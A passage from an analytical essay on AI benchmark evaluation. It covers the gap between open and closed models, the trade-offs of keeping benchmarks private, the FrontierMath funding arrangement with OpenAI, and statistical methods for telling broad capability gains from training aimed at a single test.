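Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists no newer overall figure, but it has two later results for single fields, one for cybersecurity and one for a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also compared open and closed models on cybersecurity. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten. The shortest estimate comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses Artificial Analysis's combined index.

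| Tests | Date of estimate | Open models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Eight private benchmarks | May 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | May 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Epoch's combined index | May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| Artificial Analysis's combined index | June 2026 | 2–3.5 months |
| AISI's cybersecurity tests | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch's furniture test | September 2026 | about 7 months |
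| Epoch's cybersecurity index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The gap is shortest on a well-known index that developers have a strong incentive to prepare for, and longer in narrower fields. Preparation could explain this pattern, but so could real differences between fields. In cybersecurity, AISI measured some of the largest jumps it had ever recorded when two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, appeared in April 2026.

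The estimates also differ on the trend. On Artificial Analysis's index, the gap has shrunk since peaking at nearly ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. Ihle's data show the gap growing since its low point with R1 the following month. Because the trend reverses when the starting point moves by one month, it is weak evidence about where the gap is heading.

### What a test maker can hide

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues distinguish a benchmark's content from its design. The content includes the questions, answers and scoring rules. The design is the account of what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They recommend keeping the content private and publishing the design, and examine five existing tests with this in mind.

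| Test | Questions | Design | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Secret | Published, with studies of how well scores predict college grades | The College Board |
| Face Recognition Vendor Test | Secret, often even after the test | Protocols and results published | NIST, a US government agency |
| SEAL | Secret | Broad outline published | Scale AI, which also sells training data |
| Chatbot Arena | Written by users during the test | Published | LMSys |
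| HELM | Public | Published in full | Stanford researchers |

A test maker can also publish the questions and hide only the answers. Outsiders can then check whether the questions make sense, and a model can't memorise an official solution. But a developer can pay experts to solve the questions, or have a strong model do it, and train on the results. Hiding the questions as well prevents this.

Hiding part of the scoring can also help. Truong and colleagues cite an economic model in which an evaluator announces two possible sets of weights for the parts of a test and says it will choose between them at random. Someone preparing for the test then has to spread their effort across all the parts. In the earlier ten-topic example, the teacher could neglect six topics only because the test always covered the same four. The model's result requires a test-taker who dislikes risk and knows their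 own strengths better than the evaluator does, and it is uncertain how well AI companies fit that description.

If the test maker also hides the design, outsiders can't tell what a score means. A test described as measuring general intelligence might consist mostly of programming. But publishing the design tells developers what kind of task to practise, a drawback that Truong and colleagues say less about. Keeping the questions secret does little to prevent such practice, as newer models' lead on GPQA's restricted questions showed.

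Keeping questions secret is also harder with models than with people. A student leaves the SAT remembering a few questions at most, but an evaluator who tests a closed model sends every question to the developer, which could store it. Scale AI therefore excludes models that may have seen its questions this way. Truong and colleagues recommend replacing questions regularly, generating new ones automatically or limiting how often a model takes the test. Each option has drawbacks. For example, new questions have to match the old ones in difficulty, or scores from different years aren't comparable, and a model can learn the pattern behind automatically generated ones.

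NIST avoids the problem because companies submit their face-recognition software to it, so the test images can stay with the agency. Evaluators can do much the same with open-weight models by running them on their own computers. For closed models, developers would have to hand over the weights, their most valuable asset, to allow this.

The organisation that runs a test may have a conflict of interest. Scale AI sells training data to the kind of company whose models it ranks, and the tasks in that data may resemble those in its tests. Keeping questions private also doesn't prevent selective reporting. Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result.

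### FrontierMath and its owner

FrontierMath contains several hundred difficult mathematics problems, and a typical one takes a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, and in December OpenAI reported an unusually high score on it for o3. Epoch disclosed only afterward that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it had not known about the funding.

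Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* described the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the statements and solutions for all but a planned set of 50, for which it would get only the statements. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and it acknowledged that it should have told contributors more.

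The terms gave OpenAI access to FrontierMath problems that its competitors couldn't see. In a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch mentioned a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. OpenAI could keep to this agreement and still benefit from the problems, for example by using them to choose between versions of a model.

The problems that Epoch AI held back from OpenAI allow a partial check. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports what OpenAI had access to in early 2026. OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 but the solutions to only 237. In Tier 4 it had 28 of the 48 problems, with their solutions, and Epoch held back the other 20. Epoch has published results for three OpenAI models, including those in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

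| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 | 10 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 | 11 of 20 |

If access to the solutions had helped, the models should have done better in the middle column. GPT-5.4 Pro did so in Tiers 1 to 3, but the margin could easily be chance. In Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never received from Epoch. These three results aren't independent, because they use the same 48 problems, and the held-out problems may be easier. Epoch could check this by testing other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini, on the same two sets. If they also do much better on the held-out problems, the difference comes from the problems, and it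 could still hide a smaller advantage that OpenAI's models get from access to the solutions.

Epoch AI has set different terms for a newer benchmark of unsolved problems. According to the benchmark's *FrontierMath* page, Epoch charges a fee for access to the programs that check solutions, and commits to selling that access to everyone on the same terms.

### Errors that outsiders can't see

Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later it released a new version, with 135 of the 350 problems corrected and another 12 removed, or 42 per cent altogether (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). Until then, anyone who cited a FrontierMath score had to trust that the problems were sound.

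Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model scored higher on the corrected version, but the rankings stayed similar. The errors therefore distorted estimates of each model's ability more than comparisons between models. Ihle's analysis came out two weeks before the correction and used the old scores.

Publishing the questions doesn't guarantee that they are correct either. One of FrontierMath's few public problems contained a mistake that Epoch corrected only in January 2026, about eleven months after it finalized the public set. Several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as written, and the grader had marked them wrong. SWE-bench Verified was entirely public and also had many faulty tests, but anyone with the time could inspect them, while only Epoch and OpenAI could audit most of FrontierMath.

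Testing a model on private problems can also reveal them to its developer. Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4 by hand through the ChatGPT website after technical trouble with its usual method. This sent the 20 problems held out from OpenAI through OpenAI's servers, though not their solutions.

A benchmark of unsolved problems can be public because it has no answers to leak. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 public problems, all open in August 2026, that the mathematician Thomas Bloom selected from those associated with Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check the proof without an answer key. The supply of problems is limited, however. Once someone publishes a proof, later models may have read it, so solving that problem no longer shows that they could have found the proof themselves.

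## Whether gains appear across many benchmarks at once

Evaluators can also look for targeted training by comparing a model's public scores with one another, which doesn't require a private test. Broad capability growth should raise most of the scores, while training for one benchmark should raise that score much more than the others. To tell the difference, evaluators have to know how scores on different benchmarks normally move together.

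### The dimension that most benchmarks share

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A coding test therefore predicts a model's rank on a mathematics test nearly as well as another mathematics test would.

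Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises how models' scores vary together across benchmarks. With two benchmarks, each model is a point on a graph, with its score on one benchmark along the bottom and its score on the other up the side. If the same models do well on both, the points form a long, narrow cloud. PCA finds the line along which the points are most spread out, called the first component. A model's position on this line is a weighted sum of its scores. The second component is at right angles to the first and captures as much of the remaining spread as possible. The calculation works the same way with dozens of benchmarks.

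If k benchmarks all have the same spread and every pair has a correlation of r, the first component's share of the total variance is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

Five benchmarks with a correlation of 0.71 give (1 + 4 × 0.71) / 5, or 77 per cent.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham applied principal component analysis to scores on benchmarks created since 2023, using models with scores on at least eight of them. The first component, which Burnham calls general capability, captured about half of the variance. Twelve benchmarks made up 80 per cent of its total weight, each with a weight between 0.19 and 0.30. They cover a range of areas, including graduate-level science, programming, competition mathematics and games, so a model that ranks high on this component is good at nearly everything the benchmarks measure.

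To see which components were more than noise, Burnham compared them with components from random data. The second was on the borderline and the others looked like noise. These are the benchmarks with the largest weights in the second component:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work, as an agent | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operates a computer through its screen | 0.37 |
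| OSWorld | Operates a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Builds factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solves very hard mathematics problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Answers physics questions about pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answers questions about videos | −0.35 |

The component separates models good at agent tasks from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-ranked models on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were from OpenAI, so Burnham named it "Claudiness". This pattern fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

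The estimate of half for the first component may be too high. Many models lacked scores on some tests, and Burnham filled each gap using the scores of the five most similar models, which tends to make the data look more regular than they are.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Because models take different tests, a plain average of their scores would favour any model that had taken mostly easy ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined index used earlier to compare open and closed models, avoids this problem. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it draws on 41 benchmarks. It uses item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

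expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch AI estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, without using release dates or computing power. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

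A benchmark's slope matters when judging whether a gain is suspicious. WeirdML and ARC-AGI-1 both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that moves from 140 to 145 on the index should rise from 39 to 49 per cent on WeirdML and from 25 to 48 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. The second gain is more than twice as large, but it reflects the same improvement in the model, so it is not a sign of special preparation.

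*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, fitted a similar formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, a single capability number per model accounted for an average of 81 per cent of the variation in scores. But small differences on the index mean little. In an earlier edition, Epoch AI listed GPT-5 at 150.0 with medium reasoning effort and 148.5 with high effort, although more reasoning should rarely make a model worse.

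### One score far above the others

In this invented example, a model starts at 140 on the index and has scores on five benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.1. The table shows the scores in per cent.

| Benchmark (difficulty) | Before training | After a broad gain | After training for the code benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (130) | 73 | 88 | 73 |
| Long documents (135) | 62 | 82 | 62 |
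| Mathematics (140) | 50 | 73 | 50 |
| Code repair (145) | 38 | 62 | 82 |
| Visual puzzles (150) | 27 | 50 | 27 |

After the broad gain, the other four scores imply a capability of 150. A model at that level should score 62 per cent on code repair, and this one does. After the targeted training, the other four scores still imply a capability of 140, so the model should score 38 per cent on code repair. It scores 82 per cent, which is 44 points higher.

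An inflated score also raises the index. A simple least-squares fit to all five scores in the last column puts the targeted model at about 145, which raises its expected code repair score to 49 per cent and shrinks the excess from 44 points to 33. An evaluator who suspects one score should therefore leave it out when estimating the model's capability.

*DualEval* (2026) tested this kind of detection by adding artificial contamination to real results and looking for unexpected successes. Detection worked better than chance even when it relied on estimates of the models' abilities from the contaminated results. But it was less sensitive than with estimates from clean results, because the false successes had partly changed the contaminated estimates. Evaluators of real models seldom have clean results.

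An unexpectedly high score is only a reason to look further. If an evaluator flags every score outside the range where 95 per cent should fall, a model with results on all 41 benchmarks will have about two flags by chance. A high score may also reflect a real strength. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The researchers consider this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images.

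Other benchmarks in the same field can help explain a high score. If training has improved a model's coding in general, its scores on several coding benchmarks should be higher than its index predicts. If only one score is higher, the developer may have prepared for that test, or the questions may have leaked. Earlier Claude models were strong on several agent benchmarks, so it is less likely that their developer had prepared them for only one.

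Some statistical models build in this distinction. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a bifactor model in which each answer depends on a general factor and a second factor that affects only questions from the same benchmark. Training for one benchmark should raise only that benchmark's factor. The model requires the factors to be uncorrelated, though the researchers think this is unlikely to be true of real capabilities. BenchMIRT, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), instead estimates several capabilities at once from 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks.

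### Coaching gains and general intelligence

Psychologists have asked a similar question about intelligence tests. People who do well on one part of a test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call the general factor behind this tendency g. A subtest's g loading measures how closely its scores follow g. If practice or coaching raises general intelligence, subtests with high g loadings should gain most.

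Te Nijenhuis and colleagues (2007) pooled 64 studies in which people took intelligence tests more than once. Using the method of correlated vectors, they correlated the gains on the subtests with the subtests' g loadings, which measure how well each subtest reflects general intelligence (g). The correlation was perfectly negative, meaning that gains were smallest on the subtests with the highest g loadings. The researchers concluded that the gains were specific to the tests and unrelated to g.

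The correlation alone does not establish that conclusion. In this invented example, general ability rises by 2 units, which raises each subtest score by 2 times its loading. Practice at the particular subtests adds the rest of the gain.

| Subtest | g loading | Total gain | Part from general ability | Part from practice at the subtest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.7 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
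| C | 0.6 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| D | 0.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The total gains correlate at −1 with the loadings, even though general ability has improved. A subtest's loading also depends on which other subtests are in the battery. Ashton and Lee criticised the method on several grounds in 2005, and *A general factor of intelligence fails to account for changes* (Estrada, Ferrer and colleagues, 2015) used a stricter one.

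They checked for measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing in the same way before and after preparation. For each subtest,

expected score = intercept + loading × ability

The intercept is the expected score of someone at a fixed reference level of ability. If both the intercept and the loading stay the same, only a change in ability can raise the average score. If the intercept rises, people with the same ability score higher than before, so the gain on that subtest overstates any improvement in ability.

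In one study, 477 psychology students took four reasoning tests twice, four weeks apart. In between, 170 of them practised memory tasks, 114 practised tasks involving speed and attention, and 193 did neither. All three groups improved by about the same amount, so the practice made no detectable difference and the gains came from something the groups shared, such as having taken the tests before.

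The loadings had not changed, but the intercepts had. The table compares the average gains with the gains expected if a rise in ability fully explained the gain on the spatial relations test. The loadings are relative to the spatial relations test.

| Test | Loading | Average before | Average after | Gain | Gain expected from ability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 1.00 | 12.10 | 15.03 | 2.93 | 2.93 |
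| Abstract reasoning | 0.93 | 12.04 | 12.25 | 0.21 | 2.72 |
| Raven's matrices | 0.61 | 10.47 | 11.88 | 1.41 | 1.78 |
| Verbal reasoning | 0.58 | 11.71 | 13.29 | 1.58 | 1.70 |

Estrada and colleagues concluded that the general factor did not explain the changes, but three of the four gains are fairly close to what a rise in general ability would produce. Only abstract reasoning is far off. All the students answered the odd-numbered questions first and the even-numbered ones four weeks later, so if the even-numbered abstract reasoning questions were harder, they would have hidden a gain on that test. The result is therefore good evidence that one common factor can't account for all the changes, but weaker evidence that general ability stayed the same.

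Estrada and colleagues also cite Schmiedek and colleagues (2010), who did find gains in the underlying factors after 204 adults practiced 12 tasks. Estrada and colleagues also quote the psychologist James Flynn (2007), who objected that if people's gains on a whole set of demanding tests were three times as large but had the same uneven pattern, the gains would still fail the invariance check, but nobody could dismiss them as unimportant.

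Benchmarks can fail the same check. On ARC Challenge, newer models outscored older ones that knew just as much, because of practice at multiple choice. Flynn's objection also applies to models. A developer who separately improves a model at coding, law and medicine has made it more useful, even if no common ability explains the gains.

### A shared ability or training for everything

Burnham considers two explanations for the general dimension in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Customers want all of them, so developers work on each one and the scores rise together.

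AI's history includes both narrow and broad gains. AlphaGo became better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text but overtook specialised systems at many language tasks.

Both explanations predict these correlations, so the correlations can't show which one is right. In the invented example, the broad-gain scores could come from one improvement in reasoning or from five training programmes, one for each benchmark. The working-memory experiments also showed that two abilities can be correlated even when training one doesn't improve the other.

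Several studies have found a strong general factor in language models:

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the methods differ and each percentage depends partly on the number of benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) treats its result as strong evidence of a general capability and as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. But the same result could occur if the benchmarks measure different abilities that developers happen to improve together.

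Release dates account for some of the correlation, since newer models tend to score higher than older ones on every benchmark. When Krakauer (2026) removed the average upward trend from each benchmark's scores in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the general factor's share fell only from 90 to 77 per cent. Models of the same age can still differ in size, and they learn from overlapping text. Krakauer adds that laboratories optimise for known benchmarks, which has no equivalent in ordinary intelligence testing.

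The general factor was weaker among the newest models in that study. On four benchmarks, it explained 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that reasoning models had begun to specialise. That would fit the contingent explanation, but four models are far too few to establish it.

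Size may matter even more than age. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed results from a public leaderboard of open models and found that the dominant factor seemed to be largely a stand-in for model size. Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, and scores depend on those capabilities plus measurement error. This model removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on unseen tasks better than size-based methods that ignored measurement error.

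A strong general factor across models of many sizes partly supports the deep explanation, because making a model larger improves many abilities without separate work on each. But this reasoning applies mainly to pretraining. Models of different sizes can differ in general ability even if post-training improves each one only at the tasks it covers. The general factor is therefore weak evidence that a gain from post-training is broad.

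Even a strong general factor leaves room for narrower skills. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found such a factor in Hugging Face leaderboard scores, but models that did unusually well on GPQA for their general level also tended to do so on MMLU-Pro. The researchers attribute this to skill at recalling and applying knowledge. Burnham considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic invested in coding agents and that did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, though the skills learned from that data could carry over to other tasks.

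To test the two explanations, Burnham proposes an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual. If capability is deep, scores on it should follow the general dimension even though nobody prepared for the test. If capability is contingent, a model could be far ahead on the general dimension but no better on the new test. For example, if the test has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1, models at 140 and 150 on the index should score 38 and 62 per cent. If both score 38 per cent, the stronger model's 10-point lead on the index did not extend to the new test.

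One such pair would not be enough, since the new test might measure an odd skill that has little to do with other skills. An evaluator would need several unusual tests and many models. The models should be older than the tests, to rule out preparation, and similar in size and age, to reduce other influences on the correlation. The tests should also be easier for models than ARC-AGI-3 was at launch, when scores were too close to zero to compare with the index.

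Choosing the tests is difficult too, because outsiders don't know what a model's training included and so can't be sure which tasks are unusual for it. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when leading models do badly on them. If so, a collection of well-known "unusual" tests would make the general dimension look less general than it is.

Scores can rise on many benchmarks at once because a model's general capability has grown or because its developer has trained it for each kind of task separately. The difference matters for forecasts even if all the scores keep rising. If general capability has grown, the developer can expect improvements in fields it has never trained for. Otherwise, broad progress depends on continued investment in training for each new kind of task.
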